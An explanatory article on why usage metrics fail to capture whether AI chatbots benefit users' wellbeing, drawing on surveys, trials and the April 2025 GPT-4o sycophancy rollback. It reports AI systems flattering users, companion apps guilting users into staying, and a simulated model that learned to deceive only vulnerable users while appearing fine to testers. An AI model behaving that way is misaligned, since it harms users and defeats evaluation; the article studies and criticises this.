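# Measuring how AI products affect users' wellbeing, and why usage figures are not enough

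## What do usage figures count, and what is wellbeing?

Measuring wellbeing in AI products means finding out whether people who use a chatbot are better or worse off for it. The products fall roughly into two groups. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task. AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, are mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The companies behind both keep detailed counts of what users do, because they can collect them automatically at almost no cost. Wellbeing, meaning how a person's life is going for them, isn't recorded automatically, so someone has to ask about it or infer it.

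Companies tend to treat usage as evidence of benefit. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a 2025 post about an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, reported 700 million weekly users and noted that groups who had joined at the same time grew more active over time. The post's explanation was that "as people discover these and other benefits, usage deepens". A respectable economic argument supports this reading, since adults who keep returning to a tool when they could easily do something else presumably get something out of it. This is probably right most of the time for a tool that drafts emails. The argument is weaker for products that offer company or comfort, because people also keep doing plenty of things they wish they did less.

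A proxy is a quantity that researchers measure in place of something they care about that is hard to measure. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and usage is a proxy for benefit. How good a proxy usage is depends on what the company counts.

### What the metrics count

Daily active users are the number of different people who open a product on a given day, and weekly active users the number who open it in a given week. Each person counts once, whether they asked for a recipe or talked for six hours. The return rate, or retention, is the share of users from one period who come back in a later one, such as the share of January's new users who are still active in March. Retention comes closest to measuring loyalty, but it doesn't distinguish between people who return out of satisfaction, habit, need or having nobody else to talk to. It also counts every departure as a loss, whether the user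 left because the answers were bad or because they found a good therapist.

Session length is the time between the first and last message of one sitting. A session might be long because the user was absorbed in it, or because the assistant took forty minutes to give a useful answer. Message counts have the same problem, and they go up if the product ends every reply with a question.

Ratings look more promising because the user at least expresses an opinion. In a thumbs-up rating, the user clicks a button under a reply. Most people never click, and those who do are judging a reply they read seconds ago. In a side-by-side preference, the user picks the better of two replies, which doesn't show whether both were bad or what happened when the person acted on the advice. Both kinds of rating can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users when this does not serve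 them. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

People can give the same conversation different ratings for how engaging and how helpful it was, and a single thumbs-up button would combine the two judgements. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked with an AI every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100 on several scales. Some participants got a warm, personal version that sought a relationship with them, while others got a cool, formal one. The relationship-seeking versions scored 7.4 points higher for being engaging, but the gap in helpfulness was only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

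### The parts of wellbeing

Wellbeing has several parts, which change at different speeds. Momentary mood is how a person feels now, or felt today, and it can change within the hour. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, and it usually changes slowly. Purpose is the sense that what one does is worthwhile, which people often get from tiring or unpleasant work. Social connection includes both contact with other people and the feeling of having people to turn to, so someone who sees many people can still be lonely. Clinical symptoms are signs of illness, such as lasting low mood, panic or insomnia, which clinicians judge by severity and duration. A person can have no symptoms and still not have a life that is going well.

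Tom, an invented user, is a 41-year-old night-shift dispatcher who starts talking to an assistant after his divorce. After three months, he feels calmer after almost every conversation, so his momentary mood is up. His sense of purpose is up too, because he has enrolled on an electrician's course with the assistant's help. He rates his satisfaction with life at five out of ten, the same as before. He has stopped going to football on Thursdays and calls his brother less, so his social connection is down. The conversations run late into his free nights, and he now sleeps badly enough that a doctor would be concerned.

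Tom's usage figures look good. He is active every day, has long sessions and often clicks thumbs-up. The figures would look the same if all were well with his brother and his sleep. Even a team that asked about his wellbeing could reach opposite conclusions depending on the question. His mood after a chat would suggest that the product is helping him, but how often he sees friends would be a cause for concern. Averaging the measures into one score doesn't resolve this, because someone must decide how much weight to give a night's sleep against a new career, and that is a value judgement that data can't settle. The answer may also change over time, since the dip in his social life will prove temporary if the course brings him new friends next year.

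People seem to distinguish a chatbot's usefulness from its effect on their happiness and relationships. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Three in ten said chatbots help their productivity, but on happiness and relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt. These answers show what people believe about the effect, which may differ from the actual effect.

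### How many people use AI for emotional support

Estimates range from under 3% to about a third, and much of the variation comes from how the question is worded and who is asked.

The figure of a third comes from the survey that Kirk and colleagues gave their participants before the experiment began. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. They mostly used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%) and seldom a product designed for companionship (5%). The 33% includes anyone who did this even once in the year, so the weekly figure is the better guide to habit. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study of talking to an AI, so they may have been keener on doing so than most people.

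A newer British survey gives a similar number with a different meaning. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% turned to them for personal and emotional support, 12% "very often" and 19% "occasionally". Weekly users made up 68% of the sample, so this is about 21% of all respondents. That is too high for the country, as Enock and Margetts warn about their usage rates, because they recruited through Prolific, an online research panel, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot. They cite an Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% had used one and 35% used one weekly. If 31% of the weekly users in the Ipsos survey seek emotional support, the share of UK adults is nearer 11%, plus any people who use chatbots less often but also seek support from them.

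The survey ran once, so it cannot show the increase described in the title of the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

US figures depend heavily on the definition used. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, in the February survey, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Only about half of US adults use chatbots, so the 10% is roughly one user in five. Emotional support was more common among adults under 30, at about one in five of all adults that age (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Three months later, Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classed 27% of 4,031 internet-using adults as "companion users". Such use is unlikely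 to have nearly tripled in three months. According to Newsday, the category included people who sought entertainment, relationship advice, romantic chats or connection when alone. Pew asks about entertainment separately and found that 25% of adults use chatbots for fun.

*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports the lowest figure in the range. In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, only 2.7% used chatbots for that purpose, and nearly all of those who did were also getting help from friends, family or professional services. The phrase "mental health support" probably lowers the figure considerably, because a fifteen-year-old who complains to ChatGPT about a falling-out may not think of it in those terms.

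These figures all count people, whereas OpenAI's best-known figure counts messages. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated pipeline to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games or role-play for 0.4%. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* presents these figures as disproving the myth that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion.

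The 1.9% figure doesn't disprove much, because a large share of people can use an assistant for emotional support even when only a small share of messages are emotional. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages a month, mostly about recipes, homework and spreadsheets. Twenty of them each use ten of those messages for one conversation about a personal problem. Then 20% of the people have used the assistant for emotional support, but only 200 of the 10,000 messages, or 2%, were emotional. The message share would also fall if everyone sent more messages about spreadsheets and still confided as much as before.

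Survey respondents describe their own activities, while in the message count a classifier (a program that labels text) assigns each message a single topic. A request for help wording a painful letter to one's sister can therefore be counted as writing. Another breakdown of the same data gives a much larger figure. OpenAI puts 11% of usage under "Expressing", which it describes as usually involving personal reflection, exploration and play.

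At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still about 48 million messages. The important thing to know for wellbeing would be how they are distributed among users. Forty million people sending one or two messages each per day could produce the same total as one million people sending 48 each, but the two situations are very different.

### How to tell an effect from a coincidence

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had done so. Anyone who compared people who confide in chatbots with people who don't would therefore find more distress in the first group, even if the chatbots had done them no harm or some good.

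This is self-selection, in which people sort themselves into the groups that the researcher compares. It is one source of confounding, where a third factor influences both AI use and wellbeing, so that the two are linked without one causing the other. Losing a job, for example, can lower a person's mood and also give them more time to chat. Heavy and light users also tend to use chatbots for different reasons. Rainie and Husser classed 66% of daily chatbot users as companion users, against 30% of those who used chatbots a few times a year, so comparing heavy with light users partly means comparing people who confide in chatbots with people who look things up. Researchers can adjust for such differences by comparing people of the same age, income or earlier mood, but only for differences that were measured.

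A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in everything, including things nobody measured, so a later difference between them is very likely due to the treatment. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the same model, from very cold to very warm. Their main comparison is therefore between a warm AI and a cold one, not between AI and no AI. To study the effect of repeated use, they ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had only one conversation in the month.

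Technology companies routinely run randomised experiments called A/B tests, in which some users get version A of a product, others get version B, and the company compares their behaviour. The logic is the same as in a medical trial, but companies typically compare clicks and return visits over a few days or weeks, and friendships and satisfaction with life take longer than that to change. A company could add a wellbeing question to an A/B test and run the test for three months.

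Studies use different scales, so researchers often state effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. If loneliness scores on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20, a 4-point increase is an effect of 0.2 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

A small average effect can still harm many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the loneliest 5% of people are in serious trouble, and a product makes everybody lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations. The share of people above the original threshold for serious trouble would rise from 5% to about 6.1%. Among 700 million weekly users, that is nearly eight million more people.

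An average can also hide harm to a few users. If 5% of users get worse by 1 SD and the rest do not change, the average moves by 0.05 SD. A simple two-group trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. In total, that is about six times as many people as took part in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues.

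## Why can usage rise while users are harmed?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well on usage figures, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The company published a detailed account of what went wrong, and reporters later added facts it had left out. This is probably the best-documented case of the worse version of an AI product having better usage figures.

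### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, describes how the company trains it. The model first learns from examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

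The thumbs-up signal seems to have caused much of the sycophancy, though OpenAI called this an early assessment and also mentioned other changes, including one to the chatbot's memory. The company believes that the changes, which had each looked good individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, adds that a training process with several rewards will increase whichever is simplest to increase, and agreeing with people is presumably simpler to learn than being right. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who judges an answer is the one who asked the question, which is always the case with thumbs-up clicks.

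*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the clearest account of how OpenAI chose a new version of ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with some of its users, who preferred the answers from a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it each day. But when Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand, they said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and its praise was excessive. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, and it chose HH because of the A/B test results, despite the concerns of some experienced testers.

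The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon shared examples, including one in which ChatGPT said that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

Both accounts report the good test results, the uneasy testers and the decision to launch anyway. The explanation about reward signals comes from OpenAI, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that staff blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges users had liked. Only the Times reports the name HH and the rise in daily return. It cites four employees for the rise and gives no figure. OpenAI wrote only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

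OpenAI told users that the rollback had given them a version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, a late March one that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those. The company kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Both descriptions can be true, since GG could be sycophantic and still more balanced than HH, the version it replaced.

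Some people suspected OpenAI of making ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose to keep users hooked. Lambert calls it a simple error of training and evaluation, and reports that the people who train model behaviour at the leading labs don't think about user retention at all. That may well be right, but by then ChatGPT's product team had made daily and weekly return an important measure of success. If trainers produce many versions without considering retention, and the company then picks the version that people return to most, the result is much the same as if someone had aimed for retention.

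Nobody measured the wellbeing of the people who used HH, so how much harm it did is unknown. Ratings and return visits were both higher for HH, yet OpenAI soon regretted launching it. Usage and benefit can diverge for at least five reasons, and several can operate at once.

### Impulse and considered preference

People often do things in the moment that they would rather not do. A host who sees an empty bowl of crisps may refill it, although some of the guests hoped it would be taken away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. The company in their model wants only to make its users happy, but all it can see is how long they stay.

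The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item has a probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", of triggering an impulse to go on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the user consciously decides whether to stay. The user gets an average value v from each item until they have had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that they still want more. W is the value of whatever else they could do with the time.

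A session then has two parts. While the user is still getting something out of it, they see 1/(1 − q) items on average and gain v − W from each. After that, impulse alone carries them through another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs them W. Adding up the two parts gives:

Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness adds to the length and subtracts from the value. Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and that the company changes only p:

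| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |

Usage has tripled, but the user's benefit has fallen to zero. If p rises any further, the user, who can foresee how visits will go, stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest at the point where the user's net value is zero. The company would see its figures climb steadily until people suddenly quit. The figures would also have climbed if the company had improved the content so that people wanted more of it for good reasons, so it couldn't tell the two cases apart from session lengths alone.

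When users lack foresight, a product can leave them worse off than if they had not used it at all. Suppose someone uses product A for 10 minutes, each worth +2 to them, for a total of +20. Product B offers the same 10 minutes but then keeps them for 20 more, each worth −1.5 because it is past midnight and they would be better off asleep. The extra minutes subtract 30, so the total falls to −10 while the time spent triples. A user who foresaw this would never open product B, so the example assumes one who doesn't, perhaps because the tiredness arrives the next morning and they blame it on work.

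The model was built for feeds and assumes that each item is unrelated to the next, which is untrue of a conversation. It also treats people's considered preferences as their real ones, though not everyone would agree that their plans should always override what they enjoy in the moment. Kleinberg and colleagues show that usage can mislead even without impulsive behavior, when a product takes longer to deliver less, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This may be the more common problem for a general-purpose assistant.

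Companion apps allow a fairly direct test of the impulse part, because people say goodbye to them. A user who says goodbye has made a considered decision to stop, and the app then gets one more reply. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether goodbyes are common enough to matter, and found them in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records. They then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. Two people classified the apps' replies.

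In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. They made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted as if the user needed permission to go. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies, so they are evidently avoidable. The audit can't show whether anyone at the other five companies intended the manipulation.

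De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Even a reply in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm led to 1.59 messages, partly because people were annoyed and said so. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, but enjoyment explained none of these effects. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" reply expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a neutral one. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the user had repeated that they were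 leaving, and a dashboard would count even those messages as engagement.

A company may not lose customers by manipulating them. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after the arm-grabbing reply. After the "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, it was 43, which is not statistically different from the neutral goodbye. An extra minute and a half of chat is a trivial harm, if it is one, and these experiments did not measure wellbeing. But they are good evidence that a product can increase use without increasing enjoyment.

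### Early appeal and later effect

Some products appeal to people immediately but harm them slowly. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines both stages, with different participants in each. To study first impressions, the researchers asked 500 US adults to discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of the same model. One agreed with the user, one was neutral and one challenged them. After three exchanges with each, 54.6% chose the agreeable version as the one they most wanted to keep talking to, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company using this as a preference test would have launched the agreeable version.

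To measure later effects, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 adults to one of the three versions or to a group with no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks. People with the agreeable version felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, and found them more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 SD), although they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised the standard of comparison. People with the neutral version felt noticeably better understood by humans than by the AI, while people with the agreeable version felt almost as well understood by the AI as by humans.

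The effect was small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. They also chose topics where the user might well be in the wrong, so flattery could do the most harm. Over the three weeks, the agreeable version made no difference to general emotional wellbeing. But a team that asked people how they felt after each chat would have picked the agreeable version again, and many A/B tests run for less than three weeks. People can also keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it, which is why Kirk and colleagues tracked liking and wanting separately in their month-long trial.

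### A small group inside a good average

Suppose that 1,000 people each send a chatbot 10 messages a day. After an update, 980 of them carry on as before, and 20 become dependent on it and send 110 each. Total messages rise from 10,000 to 12,000 a day, and all of that 20% growth comes from the 20 people who became dependent. A company that judged the update by average messages per user would mistake this harm for success. The median user still sends 10 messages, so a company that checked the median would see that typical use had not grown.

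Training on user feedback can by itself create a split between usage and wellbeing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a simulation in which a model acted as a therapist and learned from its patients' feedback. Most of the simulated patients were independent-minded, but a few were gullible or over-dependent and rewarded answers they should have marked down. Even when those few made up only 2% of the patients, the model learned to identify them from clues in the conversation and behave harmfully only with them, so an ordinary tester would have found nothing wrong. Real users may be less predictable than simulated ones, so the result is a warning that this can happen and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

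People disagree about how small the vulnerable group is. Altman wrote of "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, since people prone to delusional thinking are among those most at risk and could be 5% to 15% of the population. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Cases that reporters happen to find can't give a rate. But ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so even several thousand such cases would not noticeably change an average.

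### Costs that fall elsewhere

Usage figures cover only what people do inside the product, so they don't show when a conversation makes someone treat their sister worse.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this kind of harm in three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a verdict on their behaviour. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight exchanges about a real conflict from their past. Each person was randomly assigned replies that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

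People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. They were also more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by up to 62% in the imagined conflicts. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live chats and by up to 28% in the imagined conflicts. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

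Asking these users about the quality of the advice would not have revealed the problem, because many described the sycophantic AI as objective, fair or honest. The effect also held when Cheng and colleagues accounted for personality, demographics and familiarity with AI, so it wasn't confined to fragile people. Sycophancy may therefore cause two patterns of harm, with a few people in serious trouble and many more who become slightly less pleasant to be around.

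Cheng and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in their experiments, which is that they had no neutral chatbot and so could only compare praise with blame. People who have just been told they behaved badly may apologise more and like the chatbot less, and the experiments can't show how much of each gap comes from that. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral version, and found small effects on how people saw their relationships, mostly around 0.2 SD. Cheng and colleagues also measured only what people intended or wrote after a single session, not whether they later made up with the other person.

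This behaviour was common, at least in the models of the time. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In forum posts where human readers had condemned the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

Validation does help some people. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user credited a chatbot's validation with real improvements in a woman's mental health and life. Another, a ChatGPT user, had seen people pull away from friends because the chatbot kept telling them they were right. The people helped and the people harmed would probably both come back often and click thumbs-up.

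### People who leave

Companies mostly study the users they still have. Suppose 100 people use an app for 10 minutes a day, and a redesign drives 30 of them away while the other 70 increase their use to 14 minutes. Time per active user has risen by 40%, although total time has fallen from 1,000 minutes to 980. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking at how many people use a product as well as how long they stay. Long sessions and a shrinking number of users suggest that the product is hard to stop using but gives users little value.

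An A/B test can avoid the worst of this if it runs long enough and keeps counting everyone who started with each version, including those who have stopped using it. In the model, people stay until the product is worth nothing to them, so a two-week test could easily record the rise in usage but end before they leave. Even in a longer test, someone in hospital after a breakdown appears in the data as an inactive account, just like someone who has switched to Gemini, and a survey of current users would reach neither.

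### When does returning show that a product is useful?

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It does track how many people return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that they find the product useful. A spokesperson gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same reason for tracking this.

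In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse can prolong a visit, but starting one takes a considered decision. A return visit is therefore better evidence of value than a long visit. In real life, this inference depends on people opening the app on purpose, and not from habit or because of a notification. They also have to notice any harm and connect it with the app, and the harm has to fall on them and not on other people.

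A programmer who returns to ChatGPT to fix bugs meets these conditions well enough, because the code either runs or doesn't. Tom, the night-shift dispatcher, meets hardly any of them. He opens the chat out of habit when he gets home, he blames his bad sleep on the shifts, and some of the harm falls on his brother. Still, frequent use isn't always a bad sign when feelings are involved. In a study of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, more use was associated with better functioning.

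Return visits also depend on the alternatives. In the model, a person comes back when the product is worth more than W, which can happen because the product improved or because W fell. Someone who has let friendships lapse has less to do in the evening and will return to the chatbot more often even if it hasn't improved. The participants who became less satisfied with real company in the three-week experiment may have moved slightly in that direction, but nobody followed them long enough to know.

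Even where all the conditions hold, a return visit shows only that the product is worth something to the person. A version with more return visits isn't necessarily better. HH brought people back more often than the versions it beat, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. OpenAI kept using the measure, and that October a memo to staff set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

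## What should a product team ask its users?

Usage figures can't show whether people are better off, so a product team has to ask them. Psychologists have written short questionnaires on mood, loneliness and dependence, and social media companies have spent years asking users about bad experiences. A team can borrow questions from both if it knows what each question can detect.

### General state

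The WHO-5 Well-Being Index is probably the best place to start, because it has only five statements, all of them positive. Respondents say how often in the past two weeks each one has been true of them, such as feeling calm or finding their days interesting. According to CORC, a British organisation that collects measures of children's mental health, each answer counts from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and multiplying the total by 4 gives a score from 0 to 100.

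A score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, a trial with working women, treated a change of 10 points as clinically relevant. Someone who answers 3 to every question scores 60. If three of those answers drop by one step each, the score falls 12 points to 48, which meets both thresholds.

The World Health Organization (2024) publishes the index under a non-commercial licence and handles requests for commercial use separately. A company should therefore ask the WHO before building it into a product, even though CORC lists it as free to use without permission.

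A single question, usually answered on a scale from 0 to 10, can measure life satisfaction. The core module that the OECD recommends for official surveys adds questions about mood and purpose. Standard questions like these let a company compare its users with the general public. But a new version of an assistant is unlikely to shift life satisfaction within a month.

The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving covers more topics. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, used six items adapted from it, each answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was about feeling lonely and another was about having people who give support. The average was 5.52 for support but 4.20 for loneliness, which the researchers reversed so that a higher score means less loneliness. Many of these users apparently had supportive people in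 their lives and still felt lonely. A team that looked only at the average of all six items, about 4.8, would have missed this.

None of these measures covers users' skills, which matter a great deal when an assistant does people's work. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, covered them. According to 凤凰网 (Ifeng)'s *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！* (2026), the study drew on self-determination theory, a psychological account of what people need to do well. It measured life satisfaction, competence, self-knowledge and relationships. The competence items included whether people were still building new skills and whether they could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier.

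### Social life

Loneliness and contact with other people call for separate questions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both in a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They measured loneliness with the eight-item UCLA scale, which runs from 1 to 4 and covers feelings such as being left out or having nobody to turn to.

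Contact with family and friends was scored from 0 to 5. Such questions typically ask how many relatives or friends a person hears from at least once a month, with 0 for none and 5 for nine or more.

Tom, the night-shift dispatcher, shows why a team would want both the loneliness scale and the contact scale. He feels calmer than before and might not call himself lonely, so the loneliness scale could miss that he has dropped his Thursday football. But if he now calls his brother once a month instead of every week, his score on the contact scale stays the same, because his brother still counts as a contact. A team that cares about displacement should add a question about how often people meet or talk, and compare the answers over time.

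### Relation to the product

Fang and colleagues also measured how people related to the chatbot, using two scales from 1 to 5. Emotional dependence covers feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. A typical item would be whether the person gets upset when they can't reach it. Problematic use covers excessive and compulsive use that harms health or social life, so an item might be about losing sleep or failing to cut down. A programmer who compulsively works with the chatbot until 3 a.m. could score high on problematic use without feeling any attachment to it.

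Dependence is easy to confuse with liking a product. In the Character.AI study, agreement with the statement "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available" averaged 5.01 out of 7, but people would also be sorry to lose a product they simply like. Feeling out of touch after a while without the chatbots is closer to what a team should worry about, and average agreement with that was much lower, at 3.59.

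The researchers combined both items with daily usage time and several others into a single "intensity" score. This worked for their study because usage and attachment rose and fell together almost perfectly, but it would be a poor measure for a product team, since a score based partly on usage can't show whether that usage is good for people.

### Experiences

A team can often act more easily on answers to questions about what happened than on a wellbeing score. The simplest question is whether the time was well spent, or whether the person regrets it. People can answer this without knowing anything about psychology, although they can only consider the downsides they have noticed.

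Whether people meant to use the product is a separate question. Anthropic asked about this in several ways, and *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports the answers. 86% of respondents said that using AI was a considered choice, 76% that they could control how much they used it, and 69% that they could easily go a day without it. But 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit rather than need. Since 86% and 38% add up to 124%, at least 24% must have called their use both considered and sometimes habitual. A team that asked only about choice or only about habit would get a much too positive or too negative picture.

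Asking users whether the assistant led them to a bad decision only makes sense after some time has passed. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude had undermined people's judgement of what to believe, value or do. But a conversation usually ends before the person acts on it, for example by sending a resignation letter, so asking later can reveal regrets that never appear in the chat.

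A team can ask about quarrels directly or let people bring them up. The Character.AI researchers asked people how chatbots had harmed their lives. One person had argued with a jealous partner, another had stayed up until two in the morning, and a third no longer talked to their husband. Someone else used to refresh the page obsessively whenever the site went down. One answer began "It hasn't really but sometimes I lose track of time", which is a good reason to offer a text box as well as a yes-or-no option.

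Open questions reveal problems the team hasn't thought of, but they are a poor way to count them, because people mention only what comes to mind. Huxiu reports that when Anthropic interviewed 578 people about their relationships, 7% said they had begun turning to AI instead of asking other people for help, and 5% described friction or distance. Direct questions would probably have produced higher figures.

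The hardest of these questions for users to answer is whether a chat replaced a conversation with a person, because they have to imagine what they would otherwise have done. Replacement isn't always a loss. For example, someone may ask the assistant a tax question because they don't want to bother a tired sister. A useful follow-up is to ask whether they would have preferred to talk to the person.

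It is better to ask users like Tom how they sleep, and let the researchers look for the cause, than to ask them directly whether AI makes them happier, as Pew Research Center did. The direct question is simpler, but Tom blames his shifts for his bad sleep and would say that the assistant has nothing to do with it.

### Trust

More trust in an assistant is an improvement only if its answers are reliable enough to justify it. A team should compare people's confidence with how often the answers are right. Suppose half the users think ten out of ten answers are correct, the other half think four are, and the true figure is seven. The average guess is also seven, so trust appears to match accuracy, but half the users trust the assistant too much and the other half are ignoring good answers.

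Accuracy also varies by topic, so a person who asks about capital cities has good reason to be more confident than one who asks about drug interactions. The most reliable method is to ask users how sure they are that a particular answer is correct and then, with their permission, have an expert check it.

A product team should ask separately about trust in other people, because that trust might be affected if millions of people got used to an AI listener that never lets them down. Long-running social surveys measure this by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. This kind of trust changes over years and for many reasons, so asking once a year is enough.

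### What social media companies learned

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent", and the company later began asking users which posts were worth their time. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the viewing time as valued only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so both companies trained models to predict how everyone else would answer. The predictions let a company apply a small survey across a whole product, but they are also another proxy that it can optimize too far.

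Facebook also asked people whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. The New York Times reported in 2020 that users were more likely to consider a post bad if it had reached many people. When engineers changed the system to show fewer of these posts, people opened Facebook less often, and the company adopted a weaker version of the change.

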